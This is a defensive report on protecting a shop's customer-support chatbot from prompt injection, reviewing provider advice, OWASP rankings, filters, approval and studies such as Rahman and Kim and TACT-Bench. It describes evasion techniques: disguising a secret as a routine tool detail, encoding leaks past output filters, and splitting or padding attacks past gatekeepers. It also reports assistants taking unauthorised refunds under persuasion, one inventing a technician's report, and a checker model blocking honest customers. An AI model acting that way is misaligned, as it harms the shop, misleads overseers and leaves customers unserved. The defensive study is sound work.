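Doing very little is also a reasonable choice for some shops. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), an opinion piece responding to the CIO.com article, argues that a company may do better to ignore freeloaders and concentrate on serving its customers. At 45 cents a day, that is right, provided the shop limits each visitor's use and caps spending in case a script starts sending requests. Requiring a login is worthwhile for order questions, where the shop needs to know who is asking anyway, but not for questions about a table's width.

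### What the providers leave to the operator

The model providers' contracts put most of these losses on the operator. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 made the operator responsible for all activity under its account, including what visitors do through its application, and for judging whether the output is accurate and suitable. If a visitor gets a shop's chatbot to write a Python program, that counts as the shop's usage, and the shop is also responsible for catching any return policy the chatbot invents.

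Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms also left the operator to evaluate the output and decide where a person should review it. They required the operator to warn users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Anthropic's usage policy required customer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, which neither Cursor's "Sam" nor the BMW dealer's chatbot did. Both providers revise their terms, so an operator has to check the version that applies to its account.

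A warning that satisfies Anthropic may not protect the shop from customers' legal claims. The Canadian tribunal saw no reason why customers should double-check a company's website, and the German court rejected the argument that customers know to distrust a chatbot.

Hiring someone else to build the chatbot doesn't necessarily shift the responsibility. Aesthetify was answerable for its contractor's work under German unfair competition law. A shop that uses a plugin company may not have a contract with the model provider, because the plugin company holds the account. Whether the shop can recover anything after a false promise or a flood of requests then depends on what the plugin company has agreed to.

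## What model providers and security bodies recommend

OpenAI and Anthropic leave operators with most of the losses when a chatbot goes wrong, but they publish advice on how to prevent those losses. So do Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks.

None of these providers or security bodies promises a complete fix for prompt injection. The NCSC's David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that lets less privileged users misuse its authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make attacks rarer and less harmful, and that a business that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have chosen the wrong job for the model. OpenAI calls resistance to such attacks a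 "hard, open problem". Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* describes Claude as "inherently resilient", but still tells operators to limit its access to data and tools so that a successful injection does little damage.

OWASP (2026) published its current list of risks for language model applications in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection ranked first for the third year running, though it wouldn't have made the top ten if risks were ranked only by recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to security teams defending heavily against injection, so that fewer attacks succeed and reach the public record. That may be right, but there could also be few recorded incidents because few attackers have tried. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had not yet seen attackers adopt the technique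 widely.

Misinformation ranks only seventh, although it is among the most common problems in recorded incidents. A furniture shop that goes by past incidents should therefore worry about an invented return policy at least as much as a planted review. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third. Unbounded consumption, which includes running up the operator's bill, rose from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling, the category for display flaws like Lenovo's, comes last in the ranking in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

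The advice differs more on specific measures. OpenAI gives most of its recommendations in *Safety in building agents* and explains its doubts about filters in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026).

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | NCSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing outsiders' text | In user messages, never in developer messages | In tool results, never in the system prompt or plain user messages | Mark it as separate from the instructions |
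| Filtering | A useful first layer that misses well-developed attacks | Screen messages and tool results with a small model; match known attack patterns | Be wary of blocking known phrases |
| Approval | Have users confirm every tool call | Test that confirmation steps catch what the model misses | No specific advice |
| Monitoring | Score the individual steps of recorded runs | Review replies regularly; warn or ban repeat offenders | Log full inputs, outputs and tool calls; watch for failed calls |

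### Hardened prompts

Anthropic suggests hardening a system prompt by giving the model the exact wording of a refusal and telling it that text from documents and searches never overrides the operator's instructions. OpenAI suggests writing down the company's policies with examples, including unexpected situations such as a chatbot offering a refund it shouldn't.

These rules carry the operator's authority only if the software puts them in the system prompt. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide to building a chatbot for an insurance company, includes a sensible rule against making promises the chatbot has no authority to make. But the system prompt in the sample code contains only a short description of the chatbot's identity and job. The code puts this rule and the others in the first user message, followed by a prewritten reply in which Claude says it has understood. The rules therefore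 have the same message role as anything a visitor types later, and an operator who copies the code should move them to the system prompt.

Even well-placed rules can fail because of their wording. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, asked an AI agent to summarise a web page. The agent had a tool for sending data to other sites and a dummy secret that its instructions told it to protect. The page contained planted instructions to leak the secret. GPT-4o resisted ten plainly worded kinds of attack in all 200 trials. When the page instead presented the secret as a routine technical detail that the tool call needed, the two most effective versions worked every time.

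The rule against disclosure made little difference. In a separate run, the reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the rule and 38.1% without it, a smaller gap than identical runs had shown. Rahman and Kim then listed specific things the agent must not do with the secret and forbade sending it "in any form". None of 120 attacks worked against that version. When they kept the list but dropped the general phrase, the success rate rose to 48.8%. An operator could hardly have predicted that effect without testing.

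Tools also need their own hardened instructions, because general rules about staying on topic barely reduced tool misuse in Kaya and colleagues' simulated shop.

### Message roles and tags

OpenAI and Anthropic agree that text from outsiders should never go into the operator's instructions. OpenAI recommends putting it in user messages, while Anthropic recommends tool results because it trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions that appear there.

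For customer reviews, Anthropic's advice looks better even on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's own hierarchy ranks tool results lowest and the tool role was the safest place for a planted comment in the simulated shop. OpenAI's advice is mainly meant to keep untrusted text out of developer messages, where it would do the most harm. OpenAI's guide is also partly out of date. In February 2026, it still recommended GPT-5, which OpenAI is about to shut down.

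Anthropic warns that Claude may ignore the operator's own instructions, or flag them as an attack, if they arrive in a tool result. For example, if the furniture shop's order system reports that an order is late and adds a note telling the chatbot to offer a voucher, Claude might treat the note as a planted instruction. The shop should put its voucher policy in the system prompt and have the tool return only the facts.

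Anthropic also recommends telling the model where a text came from and wrapping it in JSON, a data format with strict rules about where each piece of text starts and ends. The software rewrites any quotation marks in a customer review so that the reviewer can't end the review early and continue in what looks like the shop's own text. Simple tags protect against this only if the software also removes copies of the tags from the review.

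JSON's rules apply only to software that reads the format, so the language model can still follow an instruction inside the quotation marks. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking text as data made injection harder, but presents this as a way to reduce the risk, not remove it. In the simulated shop, tags helped OpenAI's models but sometimes made Gemini 2.5 Pro easier to attack.

Rahman and Kim also tested a stronger form of separation on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The reworded attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time when the web page and the instructions arrived together, and 38.8% when the page had its own channel. They succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, a published version of the model trained to ignore commands in that channel. The differences could be due to chance, but no rate was close to zero. SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts at the crude override it was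 designed for, so the researchers had evidently set it up correctly, but its training didn't generalise to instructions that looked like part of the task. The largest commercial models have had much more of this training, and their results are better.

### Input filters

An input filter checks text before it reaches the chatbot. Anthropic suggests having a small model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, check both visitors' messages and tool results, and restricting its answer to true or false. The shop's software then uses that answer to decide whether to pass the text on. A hostile message may cause the small model to give the wrong answer, but can't make it write anything other than true or false.

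The software has to run this check every time. In a more elaborate example, Anthropic gives a financial adviser chatbot the filter as a tool and tells it to use the filter on each question. The model the filter is supposed to protect therefore decides whether to run it, and a visitor who persuades the chatbot to skip the check gets past both defences.

Anthropic also recommends filtering for known injection patterns, which David C considers weak because an attack can be reworded in endless ways. OpenAI is more doubtful about filters because, in its experience, they usually miss the most effective attacks, which increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception con artists use. One example from 2025 was an email that looked like a routine follow-up to a staff meeting and asked the recipient's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside system. It worked on ChatGPT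 in 50% of tests. Recognising such an email is as hard as recognising a lie, and filters often lack the necessary context.

The results look much more encouraging in Xie and colleagues' test of the sports retailer's chatbot. They compared a hand-written guard prompt, a ready-made classifier called GenTel-Shield, and both together on 250 genuine customer questions and 250 attacks. The ranges below cover GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and the small Ministral 3B.

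| Defence | Attacks caught, out of 250 | Ordinary questions flagged, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 to 3 | 0 |
| Guard prompt | 249 to 250 | 0 |
| Classifier | 204 | 1 |
| Both | 250 | 1 |

The test measured whether the system recognised an attack, so a model that ignored an attack without flagging it probably counted as a failure. The first row therefore doesn't mean that the unprotected models obeyed 99% of the attacks. The researchers tuned the guard prompt by hand against known attack patterns, and they took the attacks from the research project that produced the classifier. Both choices favour the defences, yet the classifier alone still missed 46 attacks. Xie and colleagues warn that the guard prompt may not work as well for other businesses or new attacks. The prompt also covers only the user's input, so its score is little evidence of how well it would catch planted reviews.

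When half the messages in a test are attacks, false alarms make up a smaller share of flagged messages than they would in practice. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 messages a day and ten are attacks. The combined defence, which raises one false alarm per 250 ordinary questions, would flag about four innocent customers along with the ten attackers. That is probably acceptable if the chatbot politely asks those customers to rephrase, but not if the shop bans them.

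Shih and Kang (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a Secure RAG-Enhanced AI Chatbot for Smart Tourism*, compared an older model with more defences to a newer model with fewer. Their chatbot answers tourists' questions about Hsinchu, Taiwan. They added defences to GPT-4o one at a time, then ran GPT-5 with only basic instructions, logging and a check for leaks. They sent each version 674 hostile prompts.

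| Version | Prompts blocked, out of 674 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defences | 5 |
| GPT-4o, hardened prompt | 213 |
| GPT-4o, hardened prompt and gatekeeper | 301 |
| GPT-4o, both, plus a rule to rely only on retrieved passages | 301 |
| GPT-5, few added defences | 249 |

An input filter checked whether a question was about tourism, whether it was similar enough to the retrieved passages, and whether it contained suspicious patterns.

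The study reports a 100% block rate for the fully guarded GPT-4o and about 85% for GPT-5. But these rates cover only 301 "high-confidence" attacks, the same number that the guarded GPT-4o blocked. Over all 674 prompts, the rates were 45% and 37%. These lower figures aren't reliable either, because the study's attack categories add up to the same 301 prompts and leave the other 373 unexplained. The guarded GPT-4o blocked none of those 373, which means it missed them all if they were real attacks, but 45% is too low if many were harmless.

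The counts show that extra defences made an older model perform better than a newer one on the same prompts, and that an explicit rule can have no effect. The hardened prompt told the chatbot never to reveal its system messages, but it blocked only five of the 19 attempts to extract them, the same number as with no defences. The gatekeeper blocked all 19.

Some attacks got past the gatekeeper by surrounding hostile text with harmless tourist trivia, which made the message look relevant. Others spread the attack over several messages, which the gatekeeper checked one at a time. The full set of defences increased the average response time from 2.1 to 3.2 seconds, though part of the increase came from retrieval.

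Rahman and Kim used GPT-4o Mini as a filter to check web pages for instructions to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. It caught all 80 reworded attacks and flagged no clean pages, even though the same model had often followed the instructions in those attacks when summarising. The researchers call this an upper bound because they had described the attack in the filter's prompt. Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them.

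### Output filters

An output filter checks the reply before it leaves the shop's server. Anthropic recommends using such checks to remove personal information and mentions of competitors, and making sure replies follow company policy. Checks for a fixed format, such as a card number, are easy to write and take little computing power.

Filters that search outgoing data for a secret fail when the secret can be written in another form. Rahman and Kim tested such a filter. GPT-4o followed planted instructions to write the secret in reverse, and the filter missed it in all 20 trials. The researchers then extended the filter to undo reversal and several other disguises, but it still missed every leak that used a simple code they hadn't prepared it for.

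False promises are even harder for a filter to catch, because they look like true ones. A reply that wrongly gives a customer 90 days to claim a discount contains no suspicious words, so the filter would have to compare it with the correct policy. A filter that uses a language model for this can make its own mistakes. For prices and deadlines, the shop's software could insert the approved text instead.

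### Approval, logs and testing

Human approval means that the software holds a tool call until someone confirms it. OpenAI advises having the user approve every operation, including those that only read data. That seems excessive for a support chatbot, since customers who have to approve each order lookup will soon approve them without reading. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch information from those that take actions, such as sending an email or updating a customer record. A shop could require approval only for actions.

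Requiring customers to approve an action protects them against a planted review, but it does not stop them from approving a refund they don't deserve. To protect the shop, OpenAI recommends the controls a company would place on a human support agent, such as a refund limit.

Some companies let the model decide when to ask for approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this approach in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes likely. A written policy on when to seek approval reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The test did not cover injection, and an attacker would also try to convince the model that no approval was necessary. The shop's software should therefore enforce any approval that matters.

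Logs help because attackers seldom succeed on the first try. David C recommends recording the model's full input, output and tool calls, and watching for failed calls. For example, a visitor who tries one order number after another will produce a series of failed lookups before finding anything. Anthropic suggests warning, slowing down or banning people who repeatedly trigger the same refusal. This works poorly against anonymous visitors, who can open a new chat. Watching for failures also misses a planted review that works the first time. Somebody has to read the logs routinely, or the shop will use them only after an attack to find out what went wrong.

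Anthropic advises testing the chatbot before launch with documents, emails and tool results that contain injection attempts, to see whether the model ignores them and whether other checks catch any it doesn't. OpenAI suggests grading each step of a run, including the tool calls, because the final answer can be polite even when the model has taken a harmful action. Anthropic's customer support guide sets targets such as keeping 95% of replies on topic and getting all quotes right, but none for resisting attacks, so an operator who follows only that guide could meet every target without testing security.

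Passing a test of obvious attacks proves little, as GPT-4o showed when it resisted all of Rahman and Kim's plainly worded instructions. Rare failures also take many runs to find. If an attack works 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 300 runs will all miss it ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Even 300 runs without a failure test only one attack on one combination of model, prompt and software, so the shop should test again whenever it changes the model, prompt or software.

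### How well newer models resist

OpenAI's newer models are much harder to attack than the GPT-4 generation. For the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 2026, the company tested Astra with GPT-Red, an AI system it built to invent attacks. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23% of the indirect attacks, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Terra (96.68%) and GPT-5.6 Luna (97.06%), according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

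OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so they have already been exposed to this kind of attacker. A test by the security company Gray Swan is a useful check because its 1,810 attacks came from Gray Swan's own public contests, not from GPT-Red. Astra also did well on this test, but much less well than the 99.79% figure might suggest. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

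Anthropic's results depend heavily on safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports figures from the company's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 used a web browser without those safeguards, 31.5% of individual attacks succeeded, compared with 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With them on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%.

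A furniture shop shouldn't count on the lower figure. Anthropic automatically runs extra classifiers for customers who use its tool for operating a computer, but an ordinary support chatbot doesn't need that tool, so the shop would have to add its own filter.

The two companies' figures don't show whose models are safer, because the companies used different attacks and tasks. Both mostly tested agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, which face more varied content than a furniture chatbot does. Anthropic now recommends Opus 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 for customer support, and its results for Opus 4.8 don't apply directly to either.

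### Why a low success rate is weak comfort

Most of these figures describe a single attempt, and attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, or 63%. The table also shows two lower rates, the average failure rates OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Astra against indirect and direct attacks.

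| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The attempts cost the attacker almost nothing. The shop pays for them, at about 40 cents per 100 short exchanges at the Haiku 4.5 prices used earlier. A limit of 30 messages a day per visitor would reduce the attacker's chance of success on the first day from 63% to 26%, but the attacker could return the next day.

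A planted review gets another chance to work each time a customer's question retrieves it. If it succeeds 1% of the time and 100 customers trigger it, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets the attacker's answer. The shop can't limit these attempts without turning away honest customers.

Real attempts are seldom independent, though. If a model reliably resists a certain attack, sending the same text 100 times won't help the attacker. SuperAlign reproduces Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, where attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with up to 200. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Presumably some of the test scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard. Even with safeguards on, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts.

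The same model had a perfect score against planted instructions in IH-Benchmark, which doesn't allow repeated attempts. The task also mattered a great deal. When Opus 4.6 wrote code in a restricted setting, none of 200 attempts succeeded, with or without safeguards. A shop's chatbot with a few narrow tools may well be closer to that setting than to an agent operating a whole computer, but Anthropic's figures don't cover such a chatbot.

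Rewording an attack can work better than repeating it. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one successful attack on GPT-4o. Some worked every time and others never did, and the average success rate was 52%. An attacker who tried two random versions would succeed about 82% of the time, rising to about 96% with three. Inventing a new attack was much harder. The researchers wrote 13 pages around new pretexts, and none worked in 130 trials. But once someone publishes an effective attack, others only need to adapt it.

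### The same attacks on an API model and on ChatGPT

Rahman and Kim also tried their attacks on ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product. They gave it a dummy secret in conversation, put the hostile pages on a public website and asked it to summarise them. Three of the four kinds of page had extracted the secret from GPT-4o through the API in 70% to 100% of trials. ChatGPT didn't reveal it in any of 48 valid trials.

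With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Even so, the contrast with the API is too large to be chance. The test can't explain the difference, because outsiders see only ChatGPT's reply. Rahman and Kim list five possibilities:

- ChatGPT may have used a different model.
- Its browsing tool may have removed the hostile text.
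- A separate classifier may have detected the attack.
- ChatGPT may have had a stricter system prompt.
- The test may have been easier to defend against, because it counted only secrets that appeared in the reply.

Rahman and Kim also write that whatever stopped the leak must lie above the base model, but this conclusion doesn't fit the first item on their list. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so if the researchers ran this test after that, they were comparing two different models as well as an API with a product.

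The last possibility also deserves weight because the agent in the API test had a tool that could send the secret to another site, and the effective attacks relied on it. The ChatGPT test included no connected service that could do this. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard checks whether data about to go to a third party contains information from the conversation, and if it does, blocks the transfer or asks the user. Safe Url probably doesn't explain the ChatGPT result, since the researchers looked for the secret in the reply itself.

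A shop that uses a model through the API doesn't get ChatGPT's system prompt, browsing tool or product safeguards. The shop therefore can't infer from ChatGPT's perfect score how its own chatbot would do, even if both used the same model. It has to test its chatbot as customers will use it, with its own prompt, retrieved reviews and tools.

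## Limiting the damage by design

A model that resists 998 of every 1,000 planted instructions still follows the other two, so a careful operator assumes that some will succeed and considers what damage they could do. For the furniture shop, the damage could range from an odd sentence to a refund paid to a stranger, depending on what the software lets the model do.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. The principle covers replies as well as tool calls, because a link in a reply can carry private data to an outsider. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably, but think that an agent built for one job can.

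A support chatbot can't follow the principle fully, because visitors' messages are also untrusted and a message asking for a return is supposed to start one. The shop can come close by letting a message trigger only actions that the customer is already entitled to take.

### Six ways to separate text from actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that apply the principle. They recommend two of them, the action selector and context minimisation, for a furniture retailer's chatbot. The other four become useful when a chatbot also reads text from outsiders, such as carriers' updates or old support tickets.

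An action selector uses the model only to match a request to an action on a fixed list. If a customer asks where their table is, the model picks "show latest order" and the shop's software displays the order page. The result never goes back to the model, so a hostile note in the order record can't influence it. The paper also suggests a stricter version, in which the software compares the customer's message with a list of approved requests, using embeddings as it does for retrieval. It runs an action only if the match is close enough. An attacker may find wording that matches the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to run. With either version, the chatbot can't discuss the result or handle a request its developers didn't foresee.

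The plan-then-execute pattern allows several tool calls, which the model lists after reading the customer's request and before seeing any results. If a customer asks the chatbot to email them the carrier's latest update, the plan is to fetch the update and send it to the address on file. An instruction hidden in the update can change what the email says, but can't add a cancellation to the plan. However, the chatbot also can't change the plan if the update shows that the carrier has lost the table. The pattern doesn't protect against the customer's own message either, because the model bases the plan on it.

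Map-reduce is a method for jobs that involve many documents. It processes each one separately, as the product recommender does when it rates one review at a time. A support chatbot could use it to count how many old tickets about the oak table mention a loose leg. A hostile ticket can falsify only its own yes-or-no answer, but the chatbot receives only those answers from the tickets.

The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. One plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reading model's answers under names such as DATE. If a customer uploads a carrier's email and asks the shop to schedule installation for the delivery date, the reading model extracts the date, the planning model requests an installation on DATE, and the software fills in the value. The planning model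 can't adapt to anything else in the email, which protects it from malicious instructions there but also makes the chatbot less useful.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, found that an injection can't add a tool call to this design. But the extracted value can still be false, and the reading model can copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

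In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools. Willison calls this an improved version of the dual-model pattern. If the program is in a suitably restricted language, the software can mark every untrusted value and track it through each step. The shop could then, for example, block any email whose recipient came from an uploaded document. This takes more engineering than a fixed list, and the marks don't catch everything. The formal analysis describes a program that chooses its next step based on an answer about private notes. The choice can reveal what the notes contain, even though the program never copies them.

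Context minimisation guards against manipulation in the customer's own message. Suppose a visitor asks for the price of the oak table and adds a long argument for selling it at a dollar. The model turns the message into a catalogue query, and the software runs the query and deletes the message from the model's input. The model then writes its answer from only the query and the result. This works only if the query has a fixed format, because a free-text summary could repeat the argument. The answer also can't reflect anything the query left out, such as the customer's remark that the table has to fit through a narrow door.

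### Which requests fit a fixed list

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, promotions, dimensions and assembly, and can also file returns, schedule installation and cancel orders. They assume that the documents it searches contain no product reviews. Kaya and colleagues found in an audit that this assumption failed at 13 of 100 shops, so an operator has to check it.

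| Request | Can a fixed list of actions serve it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours, delivery charges, return policy | Yes, with text that staff have approved | The chatbot shows the wrong text, or the text is out of date |
| Price or size of a named product | Yes, with a catalogue lookup | It shows a different product |
| Order status | Yes, with the customer taken from the login session | It shows another of the customer's own orders |
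| Starting a return | Mostly; the customer picks the item and a reason | The customer gives a false reason |
| Choosing a table for a damp kitchen, or help with a difficult assembly step | No, this needs free text | The advice is wrong, or a visitor has manipulated it |

Most requests that can cost the shop money fit a fixed list, and requests that need free text seldom need a tool. The shop can therefore handle orders through the list and let a model with no access to orders write freely about damp kitchens. A customer who wants both in one conversation will notice the switch between them, for instance when the chatbot shows an order page instead of discussing the order.

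A fixed list doesn't fully protect a customer who is tricked into pasting a hostile prompt. For example, an attacker might publish text that supposedly unlocks a discount. Identity checks don't help, because the customer who pastes it is genuine. If the chatbot can write free text, the prompt might make it leak the customer's details through a link or an image. Deleting the pasted text before the model writes its reply makes this much harder, and limits on links and images add a second barrier. If the chatbot can only choose from the list, the prompt can at worst start an action the customer didn't want, such as a return, and a confirmation button outside the chat would let the customer stop it.

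Visitors can also damage the company's reputation without accessing any data, for example by getting the chatbot to insult its owner and posting a screenshot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this the largest problem for the furniture retailer, so they want to keep the chatbot on topic. A topic classifier doesn't ensure this, because a visitor can attach an unrelated request to a real question about a sofa. Prewritten replies remove the problem, and context minimisation reduces it. Neither prevents faked screenshots, as apparently happened to Chipotle, so the retailer should keep transcripts to check them against.

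### One refund, three designs

Suppose a customer tells a furniture shop's chatbot that a $600 table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund. The shop could let the model read the refund policy and issue the refund itself. It could have the model propose a refund and let ordinary code check the proposal against the order record and the shop's rules. Or it could have an employee approve each proposal.

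*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a persuasive customer gets a model to break policy, with and without a check. The simulated retailer had 33 tools and a written policy. GPT-5.6 Sol played customers who wanted something the policy prohibited, such as a refund to an unapproved gift card or a return after the deadline. These customers couldn't see the policy and changed their approach when the assistant refused. Six models played the assistant.

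When the model decided alone, it took an unauthorised action in 17.3% of these conversations on average. The rate ranged from 6.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 24.8% for Mistral Large 3. Checks in code reduced the average to 8.4%. A second model, which read the whole conversation and approved or blocked each change, reduced it to 6.6%.

The second model had a small advantage, but it often obstructed honest customers. In 1,242 ordinary conversations, the code checks intervened 32 times and blocked only calls that the customer's request didn't justify. The second model intervened in 307 conversations. Often it only delayed a legitimate change until the assistant completed a missing step, but in 101 conversations (8.1%) it never approved a legitimate change, and almost all of those customers left without what they needed. The difference between 8.4% and 6.6% could also be due to chance, because the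 test had only 17 kinds of scenario.

The code checks missed some attacks because they used only the proposed action, the database and earlier tool results, and some violations were visible only in the conversation. A check can also fail if it relies on a fact the model has invented. In one test conversation about a damaged sofa, the assistant shipped a replacement and recorded that a technician had declared the sofa a total loss, although no technician had seen it. The furniture shop's code should look for the technician's report and ignore the reason the model gives.

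The assistants were also easier to manipulate after they had handled an unrelated, legitimate request from the same customer, whereas a rule in code applies the same way to every request. The overall failure rate, which includes permitted requests left unfinished, rose from 39.3% to 56.3% after such a request.

There is no comparable figure for human approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or annoyed people stop reading what they approve, and that experts often ignore good suggestions while laypeople rely too much on suggestions. Approval can still take less work than handling each case by hand. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a live system in which staff first accepted or corrected each suggestion, and the software then took over selected cases. In a comparison with about 15,000 customers per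 group, the system cut staff's active time by 39% without reducing support quality. The comparison did not cover resistance to fraud.

A check in code costs little to run. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) tested one in simulated retail support with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the check, the average model cost per conversation, including the simulated customer, rose from 25.6 to 26.1 cents. Using a model as the checker costs much more. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports about 40 cents per conversation for its version, which reviews the conversation after every customer message.

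| Design | Added cost | Added delay | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | None | None | A persuasive customer; 17.3% of attacks led to an unauthorised action |
| The model proposes and code checks | Writing and maintaining the rules; about half a cent per conversation to run | Typically under a millisecond per check, plus a retry after a block | Missing rules and false reasons; 8.4% of attacks led to an unauthorised action |
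| A person approves | About 80 cents, if an employee who costs $24 an hour takes two minutes | Minutes in working hours, or until the next morning | A tired or deceived employee; no comparable measurement |

Code can also limit how much a successful attack is worth. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the largest automatic refund is $L$, the expected loss per attempt is at most

$$p \times L.$$

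For a $600 table and a model that decides alone, the expected loss is $0.173 \times 600$, or about $104. With code checks and a $50 limit, it is $0.084 \times 50$, or $4.20. These amounts are only illustrative, because the test covered many kinds of request besides refunds. Still, the limit reduces the loss twelvefold, while the other checks halve it. Code can also refuse a second refund on the same order, so an attacker can't profit from repeated attempts.

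Given these figures, it is better for code to pay small refunds and for an employee to handle the rest, including the $600 table. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) supports this division. A sound check in code never passes an action that breaks the written rules, so even an overcautious one can safely reduce the number of cases that people have to approve. Employees then have more time to look at the photograph of the cracked leg.

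### The case against strict designs

Critics object that a tightly restricted agent isn't worth having. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, argues that the abilities companies want most, such as reading private data, understanding outside text and taking action, are the ones that make an agent dangerous. It also argues that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents too much, though it gives no figures. Other tests confirm that restrictions can make an agent much less useful.

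Palumbo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on banking, travel and office tasks under several sets of rules. With only a reminder of the user's request after each tool result, it completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, and 14.1% of attacks succeeded. A stricter rule, close to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle, prohibited consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted text. It cut successful attacks to 0.6% but also cut completed tasks to 33.2%. More specific rules, based on whether the user had requested the action and where its target came from, allowed 62.5% of tasks and 0.9% of attacks. These rules gave most of the strictest rule's extra protection, but the agent still completed about 21 percentage points fewer tasks than with the reminder alone.

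Fixed checks in code have had mixed results in customer service. Kang and colleagues tested them on simulated airline requests, some of which the agent had to refuse. With GPT-5.4, the checks raised the share of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly from 86.5% to 96.9%, but cut the share of permitted changes it completed from 43.3% to 21.2%. On the same airline tasks, Palumbo and colleagues' checks raised overall success from 74.7% to 81.5%. The two studies used different models and rules, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the second shows that checks in code don't have to make an agent less useful. Palumbo and colleagues' software gives the model the reason for each refusal, so the model can correct its proposal. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with their checks than without them.

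*Twin Agent* (2026) recovers some of the lost flexibility by letting one agent explore untrusted material freely and send only short hints to a second agent that can act. This design kept much of the original usefulness and greatly reduced successful attacks. The operator can adjust the balance between usefulness and security by changing how much the hints may contain. But an attacker may control the agent that writes the hints, so the design has no formal guarantee. For a furniture shop, a fixed list of order actions is simpler and loses little usefulness.

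Writing the rules also takes work, and errors in them can go unnoticed. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate company policies into formal rules, and warn that the translation can omit or invent a condition, so someone has to check it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context that formal rules can't easily express. Rules about what a customer said are awkward too. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises a published set of airline rules that searched the conversation for listed keywords, since a customer can evade them by using other words. The furniture shop can avoid this by having customers choose "arrived damaged" or "changed my mind" from a form.

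A useful set of rules can be short, however. In *LivePI* (2026), researchers protected a personal assistant with access to email and a crypto wallet. Seven custom rules, added to ready-made ones, reduced successful attacks in their tests to zero and caused little trouble in ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote those rules for the risks they were testing, so zero is a best case. A shop's chatbot has fewer tools, so it probably doesn't need more rules than this assistant did.

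Fixed procedures can also save money once they exist. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on IT operations, estimates that a task takes 10,000 to 50,000 tokens when agents run it, 1,000 to 5,000 when a model only interprets or classifies text at set points, and none when ordinary code does everything. An action selector belongs in the middle group.

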